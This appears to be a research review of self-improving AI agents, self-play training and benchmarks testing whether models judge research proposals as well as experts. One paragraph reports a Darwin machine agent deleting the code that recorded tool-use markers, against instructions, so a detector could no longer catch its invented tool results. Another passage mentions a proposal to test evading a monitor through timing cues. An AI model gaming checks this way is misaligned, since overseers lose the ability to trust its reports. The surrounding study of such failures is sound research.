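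In all these systems, people had fixed the benchmark, the starting agent and the rule for choosing a parent. The Darwin machine's developers had also written the procedure o1 uses to decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this a bottleneck and make the procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. Their agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance to it. A procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading mathematics, a field it had not been developed on. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred procedure rather than the transferred task-solving code, so at least some skill at deciding what to improve carries over between fields. People still supplied the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing a parent.

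### Can a model find the faulty part?

A repair is unlikely to help if the agent has blamed the wrong component. One failed job is poor evidence, because any component it used might be at fault. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, work out how comparing several runs could narrow the list. Let $C$ be the set of components under suspicion, $M$ the set that are really faulty, and $s$ the chance of repairing a faulty component once the agent has picked it. If the agent picks a suspect at random, its chance of making a successful repair is

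$$p = s\,\frac{|C \cap M|}{|C|}$$

Suppose a failed job used six components, one of them faulty. An agent that guesses has a one in six chance of picking the faulty one. If a second job failed for the same reason and shared only two components with the first, the chance rises to one in two. Comparing the agent with another version that solved the same job can also rule out components.

The argument assumes that the failures have a common cause. If one job failed because of bad retrieval and the other because of bad arithmetic, the components the two jobs share may all be sound, and comparing the jobs will mislead the agent.

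With these comparisons added to the Huxley-Gödel search, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The improved scaffold also worked with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. These figures are impressive, but they measure the result of the whole search, not how often the model identified the right fault. The simulations by Liu and colleagues don't establish this either, because they assume that comparison improves the diagnosis and calculate what follows.

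Direct tests of how well models diagnose failures gave discouraging results in 2025. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gave models the logs of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for finding the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures are probably too low for current ones. But a self-improving agent's task is harder in one respect, because it must also find what caused the bad step. For example, a job can go wrong at the twelfth step because of a badly worded instruction that the agent received before the first, and only changing that instruction will prevent the next failure.

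The Darwin machine's diagnosing model received the hidden tests for the failed task and their results, which an agent in ordinary use would not have. The model might therefore have written answers to particular tests into the agent. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the changes, and the final agent also did better on another benchmark and with other models.

An agent can check a diagnosis by experiment. If it suspects that its retrieval is at fault, it can take a sample of old ledgers for which a person has marked the right entries, supply those entries directly, and run only the other stages. If the diagnosis is right, success should rise from 59.9% to about 85.5%. If success hardly changes, the fault is somewhere else. This test takes more work than reading a log, but it lets the agent estimate how much a perfect repair would improve success before building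 anything.

Estimating the gain from a particular edit is harder. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) fitted a simple formula to 96 edits whose effects they had measured, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. The rank correlation between predicted and measured results was only 0.18 to 0.34. A search guided by the formula scored 87.0% with GPT-4o on unseen Python problems, against 85.1% for Huxley-Gödel selection with the same number of tests. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 86.6% and 86.5%.

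The formula can still be useful despite its low accuracy because applying it to another edit takes almost no computation, although Darzi and colleagues had already used most of their tests on the 96 examples. A language model that reads the edit might predict better than a formula based on eight numbers. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a step toward this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives an early signal on each task before the full test. The system improves the reviewer along with the coding agent.

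### Systems that set their own exercises

A model can also improve by choosing what to practise. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in two roles. As proposer it writes a small programming task, and as solver it attempts the task several times. Running the program settles whether an answer is right. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

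$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The largest rewards go to tasks that the solver can only just manage. A task that it gets right in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one that it gets right in six earns 0.25. Tasks that it always gets right or never gets right earn nothing.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. But the proposer's learned judgement contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver alone and left the proposer to write tasks without reward, the average fell by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on valid tasks, whichever ones the proposer picked. *Learning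 to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a larger effect in a system that turns stories into optimisation problems, where average accuracy across benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 75.1% without training for the proposer.

Difficulty is an imperfect guide to what is worth practising, since two equally hard tasks can teach different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces it with a measure based on gradients. The gradient $g$ of a task is the direction in which training on that task would shift the model's internal numbers. The proposer earns more when $g$ points the same way as $g_{\text{ref}}$, the gradient from a set of reference problems:

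$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

This beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The gain on mathematics is less surprising because the reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems. The same experiment also confirms that the difficulty reward adds little on mathematics, where training with it scored 47.7% and a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0%.

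When the developers applied the method to theorem proving, the proposer could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, which match the reference very well but teach the model almost nothing. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty largely stopped the copying.

Narrowing of this kind is common in self-play. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that proposers settle early on a few question templates that satisfy the reward, and that standard diversity measures miss this narrowing. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats collapse as the normal outcome when either the reward or the filter on new tasks fails. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) treats the filter as more important than the reward, because training stayed stable with every reward tested when the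 filter was strict and with none of them otherwise.

The proposer in Absolute Zero chose exercises only within a subject that people had picked. They limited it to three kinds of Python task, in which the solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. They also supplied the reward and the method of checking.

### The pull towards what is easy to measure

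Every modern system described here ranks its options by their effect on a score, so it has no reason to choose an improvement that doesn't affect the score. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's users care most about being warned when a ledger looks fraudulent, but the benchmark counts only correct totals. Fraud warnings would never appear in the table of possible repairs. The agent could carry out every step of the loop correctly and still spend all its effort on retrieval and arithmetic.

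Among improvements that do affect the score, selection also favors those with large gains that show up quickly. A change that adds 13 points in the first hundred jobs will beat one that adds three points and takes thousands of jobs to confirm. A change that makes later edits easier may add nothing at first. Judging a version by its clade partly corrects for this, because the version gets credit for its descendants' scores, but those scores still come from the same benchmark.

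The problem is worse in subjects without a reliable checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer can set the difficulty of a programming task by counting successes, but has nothing comparable to count for a task such as interpreting a subtle metaphor. It then tends to favour tidy, familiar tasks like those in its training data. If developers respond by keeping to subjects that a computer can check, they, rather than the model, end up favouring the convenient tasks.

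Sometimes a system changes the measurement itself. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin machine to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had never used. To detect the fault, they had the software record markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the result. One version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It still invented results, but the detector could no longer catch this. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they saw more of this behaviour when they didn't hide it.

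Letting the agent revise its own score doesn't solve the problem, because it still needs a way to judge the revision. A Gödel machine judges a new utility function by its current one. If the bookkeeping agent did the same, it would have no reason to count fraud warnings in its score, because they don't increase the number of correct totals. The reason would have to come from somewhere else, such as its users' complaints or the purpose they gave it.

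## Can models tell a promising research proposal from a weak one?

If we test a model's judgement against experts' preferences, how much we can learn depends on how much the experts agree with each other.

### How far do experts agree?

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice tested whether separate committees make the same decisions about the same papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

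The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Two committees that each accept a share $a$ of the papers at random would disagree on a share

$$2a(1-a)$$

which comes to 35.1% at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%. So the real committees did better than chance, but only by about a third. Choosing the very best papers was not much better than a lottery. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special slots, and had only three in common.

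Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many papers could go either way. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers that had split the committees, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses. But in another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Co-authors who had submitted several papers together also disagreed about which of their own papers was better roughly a third of the time.

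To find out how much of a score is personal opinion, Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general leniency, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. About half of the variation in scores that wasn't due to leniency came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

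Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the scores against citations. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.051), partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and one of these papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at recognizing strong ones.

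These reviewers judged finished papers that included results. Someone judging a proposal also has to guess the results, so there is probably even more room for disagreement.

### Anthropic's test with safety proposals

Baig and colleagues designed their benchmark, TASTE, around this problem. They took 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated them. They then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. The model wrote new proposals for these questions, and Baig and colleagues kept three for each, or 135 in all. One proposes to test whether an AI system that has already worked under a monitor can get past it by using what it noticed, such as delays.

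Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often researchers in different pairs agreed on proposals for the same question.

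| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise it. Agreement reached 68% only on judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about afterwards. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them involving the same researcher's preferences, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

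Agreement this low can make an experiment useless. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred model-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference in quality, and the even split is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

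Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals for the benchmark only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. They had to estimate agreement because the proposals in most pairs answered different questions, and often no researcher from another discussion pair had scored both. For each proposal, they therefore drew a score from people who hadn't discussed it with the original researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

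These should be fairly easy cases, since a confident expert saw a wide gap in quality. Yet Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, matched the researchers' preference on only 60% of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 58%. Most of the others scored close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. All 19 date from July 2026 or earlier.

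With so few pairs, luck matters a lot. A model that guesses on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. Fable 5's score is therefore only about two standard errors above guessing. It is also the best of 19 scores, and the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would typically get 59% or 60%. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the same proposals turn up in several pairs.

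Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible, more than three standard errors above chance, but 61% with them hidden.

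The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals appear ten times each, and removing the pairs that include them leaves 52. On those pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, but 52 pairs are too few to establish that a difference of this size is real.

The models did worst on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 31% on these, while the researchers' agreement was 82%. Baig and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although the instructions for both people and models were to judge the content instead. The verdict depended mainly on fit to the question in 42% of the models' written justifications for these pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points across five models. This helps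 explain why models scored below chance, but not why they failed to rise above it, since Fable 5 still scored only 47% with the question hidden.

The models may also notice qualities that they then ignore when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues separately asked them which proposal in each pair was more novel. Claude Opus 4.8's answers had a correlation of 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but −0.04 with its own. It could apparently recognise the kind of novelty that the researchers preferred, but did not use it when choosing. By contrast, the models' judgements of which proposal was more important closely matched their own choices but had little relation to the researchers' choices.

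Some readers questioned whether the comparison with people was fair, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models didn't. Baig and colleagues conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They defended testing models alone, arguing that a good reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

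### Choosing a project's next step

A proposal usually competes with other ways of continuing the same project. Trehan and Chopra tested this kind of choice with 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded the recommendations of each paper's researchers and the alternatives from similar papers into a standard form, so that style wouldn't reveal which direction the researchers had recommended.

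Each of the eight models, all from late 2025 or earlier, judged every pair twice, once in each order. A model aligned with the researchers if it picked their direction both times. Trehan and Chopra called it a stable divergence if the model picked the other direction both times. A model guessing at random would align on 25% of pairs, stably diverge on 25% and switch its pick on 50%.

Alignment ranged from 45.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 67.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, so every model did much better than guessing. Stable divergence ranged from 15.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Models often diverged on the same pairs. At least four of the eight models preferred the other direction on 24 of the 80 pairs, and all eight did on three.

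In one of these disagreements, researchers had found a more efficient way to adapt a model to mathematical and scientific problems, and they wanted to build it into existing software for running models. GPT-5.2 Pro classed that as engineering and recommended testing whether the method worked more generally. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the researchers' plan because deployment would show that the method was useful in practice. Both choices are reasonable, and the better one depends on the project's goal.

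Ten people with a median of three years' experience in machine learning also tried the task, and picked the researchers' direction in 61.1% of their answers. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, although it falls in the middle of their range. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%, compared with 25% for the models.

The models' results can be put on the same scale by averaging over single showings. When a model's choice changes between the two orders, it picks the researchers' direction exactly once, so this average equals its alignment rate plus half its rate of unstable choices. The average is 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures still can't be compared fairly with people's results, because people answered only 23 of the 80 pairs, chose how many to attempt and could abstain when a question seemed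 unclear.

A high score wouldn't necessarily show good judgement. Trehan and Chopra calculated that always picking the direction whose text was more similar to the project's description would match the researchers' choice on 80% of pairs, more than any of the models managed. A paper's own next steps tend to resemble the paper, so the test favours directions that continue the existing work, even though a good adviser sometimes tells a team to change course.

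### Predicting which papers others will cite

Citations avoid the need to ask anyone's opinion, at least directly. For *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues collected papers from early 2024 that had at least 20 citations, and narrowed them down to 38 on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward, for mathematics, coding and reasoning. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

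$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Mahajan and colleagues used the slope $b$, which they call citation velocity, to measure how much a paper had helped its field. A model described each paper's central idea without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking using Elo scores, as used in chess. A model's taste score was the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

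Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did badly. Results were about the same whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gather citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but these often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues treated that score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, and concluded that the models fell short of it.

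They did not call the models worse than people, because they had no human scores to compare them with. The NeurIPS follow-up suggests that people might do badly too. Its reviewers had whole papers to read, and their scores still had almost no correlation with citations among the accepted papers. Both studies also compare only work that had already succeeded, so neither tests well whether a judge can spot a hopeless idea. And a paper can gather citations quickly because its researchers are famous or could afford large experiments, which a description of the idea wouldn't reveal. Models trained on citations or journal decisions predict them better, but those outcomes can still depend on things other than the quality of the idea.

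### Could the models be right and the experts wrong?

If experts are so inconsistent, perhaps a model that disagrees with them simply has better judgement. The objection sounds plausible, but inconsistency alone doesn't support it. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

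$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

so agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model that is right with probability $m$ matches a researcher's label with probability

$$mq + (1-m)(1-q)$$

which rises with $m$. A model exactly as good as the researchers would score 77% on TASTE, and a perfect one would score 87%. Fable 5's 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal only about 64% of the time.

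Better judgement can lower a model's score only if the researchers tend to make the same mistakes. They may well, since all ten came through two organisations in the same research community, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Most experts also thought the unit distance conjecture was true until a model disproved it. On 63 pairs, though, most of the other researchers whose scores could be compared backed the original label, and Fable 5 agreed with them on 64%. For Fable 5 to be right on all of these pairs, the researchers would have to be wrong together on more than a third of them.

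The results under different instructions also weaken the objection. In the main TASTE test, Baig and colleagues told models to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals, so a wrong answer was a failed prediction even if the model had good reasons to disagree. When they asked for the models' own preferences instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, and Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Trehan and Chopra returned to the stable divergences and asked the models to predict what the project's researchers would choose. The models still chose the other direction in 72.6% of cases and switched to the researchers' choice in 7.0%. These models mostly couldn't predict the researchers' views, as people who disagree with their colleagues for good reasons usually can.

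Better judgement also can't explain choices that depend on which option comes first. In Trehan and Chopra's study, 12.5% to 28.7% of choices changed with the order, depending on the model. On TASTE, reversing the order changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, but Fable 5's by only about 4.

Models sometimes judge research better than experts. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that models predicted experimental results more accurately than neuroscientists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested how well models and experts could predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A system built on a specially trained GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts.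 Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that former journal editors usually preferred AI-written feedback on unpublished papers to feedback from well-paid experts. This is weaker evidence, because a reviewer can comment usefully on a paper without knowing whether the project was the best one to pursue.

Measured results can settle disagreements about what will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides 11,488 pairs of ideas with benchmark results that show which did better, so if a model and an expert disagree about a pair, the results show which was right. In the TASTE discussions, about 23% of the disagreements between researchers were about what would work, such as whether a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from giving different weight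 to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Benchmark results can't settle those disagreements because they don't measure how much weight each criterion should get.

A more direct test would take pairs of proposals on which models and experts consistently disagree, and have equally skilled teams carry out both. If the models' choice turned out better 60% of the time, it would take about 100 pairs to distinguish this from chance by two standard errors. At the scale of Anthropic's fellowship, with two people working for four months on each project, the test would take more than 130 person-years of work. Someone would then have to judge which finished project in each pair was worth more, preferably without knowing which one the models had chosen.

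## What do models propose when they choose the direction?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto have already run a smaller test like this, but with ideas that people and a model wrote, not ideas they ranked. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas and reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers scored the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the experts', and the model's lead largely disappeared.

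Most of the evidence on what models propose consists of ratings of ideas that nobody has tried. These ratings may overstate how good models' ideas are, because a reviewer can tell from a page of text that an idea is unusual but may not notice that the data it needs doesn't exist. Si and colleagues also chose the broad topics, so the model only decided what to do within them.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

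In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues gave models more freedom. They covered four fields: machine learning systems (the software and hardware that run models), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each field, they collected tens of thousands of papers published by the end of 2025 and another 1,136 to 5,188 published between January and August 2026. Agents running on six models could search only the older papers. Each agent had 20 steps to search, take notes and write one proposal. A group of agents usually produced 300 proposals, and the total was more than 90,000.

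Zhong and colleagues scored each group in two ways, one of which compared citations. For each proposal, they found the 2026 paper whose reference list overlapped most with the proposal's, and divided the number of papers that both cited by the number that either cited. They averaged these scores, then did the same in reverse, matching each 2026 paper to its closest proposal. They combined the two averages so that a group couldn't score well by covering only a small part of the literature.

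For ideas, a language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and gave credit for every part that at least one of them shared. Rare matches earned more credit. If a share $p_i$ of the 2026 papers have part $i$ in common with another 2026 paper, the weight of that part is

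$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers share a problem with another paper but only 4.0% share an approach. Matching a problem therefore has a weight of 1.8, and matching an approach has a weight of 4.6, about two and a half times as much.

The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with each other. It is 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas, which is quite low because researchers mostly do different things. For example, two papers that each cite 30 others and share ten of them overlap by 20%.

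The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of proposals reached half on either measure. Both figures are lower than they should be, because each 2026 paper could be matched against over a thousand other papers but only 300 proposals. However, group size explains only a small part of the gap. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the groups for two of the models to match the number of human papers, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

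The human papers had another advantage that is harder to remove. Someone writing in August 2026 could respond to a discovery from March. If two teams did, their papers would match on a problem that nobody could have known about at the end of 2025. A fairer comparison would use proposals that researchers wrote using only the older papers.

The scores may also not apply to the leading models, because the six tested were not the strongest available and included fairly small or cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Within this set, though, the four newer models averaged 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two from before 2026, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

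### Is the problem what to study, or how to study it?

All the models matched the problems and motivations in human papers more often than the approaches and plans. Much of this difference arises because approaches are more specific, since human papers show the same pattern when compared with each other. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, reached roughly a third of the human level on each part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further below the human level on research plans, where it reached at most about 3% of that level, than on problems, where it reached 4% to 18% depending on the field and the instructions.

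For example, some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory slows the model down. A 2026 paper dealt with this by retraining the part that selects experts so that it favours recently used ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem without changing the model, by using the prompt's topic to predict which experts to fetch in advance. This proposal isn't obviously worse, but it counts as a miss because the researchers did something else.

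Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. But this depends on how much help the agents had in choosing. In one analysis, Zhong and colleagues labelled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research, using as many proposals as there were human papers. The table shows how many different tasks, methods and task-method pairs appeared.

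| Source of the documents | Tasks | Methods | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers from 2026 | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents with a definition of the field | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents with a list of its common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

When Zhong and colleagues let agents choose for themselves, the agents covered 36 of about 200 possible tasks, and a list of what was popular barely helped. Agents covered nearly as many tasks as the human researchers only when they were given topics and could see what others had proposed. Even the agents with the most help reached only about half of the pairings that people used, weighted by how often people used them.

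Agents without an assigned topic also repeated each other a great deal. Zhong and colleagues measured a group's diversity by the weighted share of each idea that did not appear in any similar proposal from the group. Human papers scored 84% to 88%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when it chose its own topics, and K2 Horizon, a much larger open model, scored 38% to 66%. Choosing a direction therefore seems to be a serious weakness for these models, one that assigned topics partly hide.

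### Is this a test of conformity?

The matching scores give no credit to good ideas that researchers missed. They also reward agreement with the research community's choices, which may not be sensible. A preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues, described in Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), suggests that breakthroughs in AI draw so much attention to the winning approach that the variety of ideas in computer science shrinks. If so, a model could lose points for proposing less popular approaches.

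Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking eleven reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the documents formed matched pairs of a proposal and a paper, and the other half had no counterpart. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, the reviewers should have rated them at least as highly as the matched ones.

Reviewers gave the matched proposals 54.2 out of 100 for expected success and the unmatched ones 46.6. The human papers got 69.0 and 72.4. Feasibility scores showed a similar pattern, but the unmatched proposals' overall rating was only 1.3 points lower. The evidence is fairly thin, with 48 proposals in each group and two reviews of each.

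The comparison with human papers is weaker still. Reviewers guessed that a proposal was AI-generated in 86% of cases, compared with 39% for the papers, so the blinding was largely ineffective. The papers also had an unfair advantage on expected success because they described projects that had already produced publishable results.

The differences between models support the original objection. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. It scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. A model's matching score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its proposals, possibly because a vague proposal is easier to match than a precise one. The review gives some reason to doubt that models are producing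 many good ideas that researchers have overlooked, but the 18% figure doesn't mean the models have 18% of a researcher's taste.

### Many ideas of the same kind

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models have. They started with 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea, with a motivation and a method. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by motivation and method. There were seven kinds of motivation, such as a missing explanation or a shortage of resources, and seven kinds of method, such as a formal derivation or a new tool.

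Models proposed connecting or combining existing work much more often than humans did. The need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12.1% of human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of model ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas.

For example, a model might read several papers on the bookkeeping agent's memory and several on its use of tools, then suggest a framework that combines the two. A researcher might instead notice that the memory assumes ledger entries arrive in date order, and replace that one part. The verb "integrate" summed up 34.2% of ideas from two of the models but 2.35% of human ideas, while "replace" summed up 0.92% of those models' ideas and 9.13% of human ideas.

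To measure the whole difference, Chen and colleagues calculated how far each model's mix of labels was from the human mix:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|P(c)-Q(c)\big|$$

Here $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and model ideas with label $c$. The result is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to be relabeled to match the human mix. For motivations, it ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52% for GPT-OSS-120B.

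Extra reasoning made the models' ideas less like people's. When Chen and colleagues turned on reasoning mode, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't make the ideas more like people's. So too little reasoning or information probably isn't the main cause of the difference, at least for these two models.

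The set-up may exaggerate the difference between models and people. The instructions asked models to find gaps across a handful of papers, which comes close to asking them to connect those papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers had no such instruction, and they could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of other reading. Chen and colleagues also had a model extract the human ideas by looking for how each paper departed from earlier work, which could have made those ideas look less like combinations. The pattern held when they reworded the instructions, but they didn't give people the same task as the models, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the task.

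Individual ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly better than the human ideas for identifying a specific obstacle and avoiding generic wording, yet its mix of motivations was still far from the human one. Someone who wants one idea may hardly notice the narrow range, but it matters more for an agent that has to generate many ideas and pick among them. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* reports that more varied ideas significantly improved agents' results on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks.

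### What happens when many agents choose at once?

A laboratory that runs thousands of agents has an additional problem, which is that agents with similar judgement will favour the same projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose a project in AI safety, their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. Averroes Labs says that people spread out far more.

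Averroes Labs suggests that agents should choose research directions partly at random. An agent first divides the field into five to ten options, thinks of two or three example projects for each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It then draws one option with a real random number generator, because models are bad at picking randomly on their own. It divides that option the same way and draws again, repeating the process until it reaches a single question it could test with a first experiment.

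With this method, the agents were as spread out as if they had split over about 890 projects. The random draw caused this spread, since agents that listed options and then picked their favourite weren't clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

If each of the 120 agents picks independently from 60 equally popular projects, they will cover about 52 different projects on average, and each agent has an 86% chance of sharing its project with at least one other. With 890 equally popular projects, they will cover about 112, and the chance of sharing falls to 13%.

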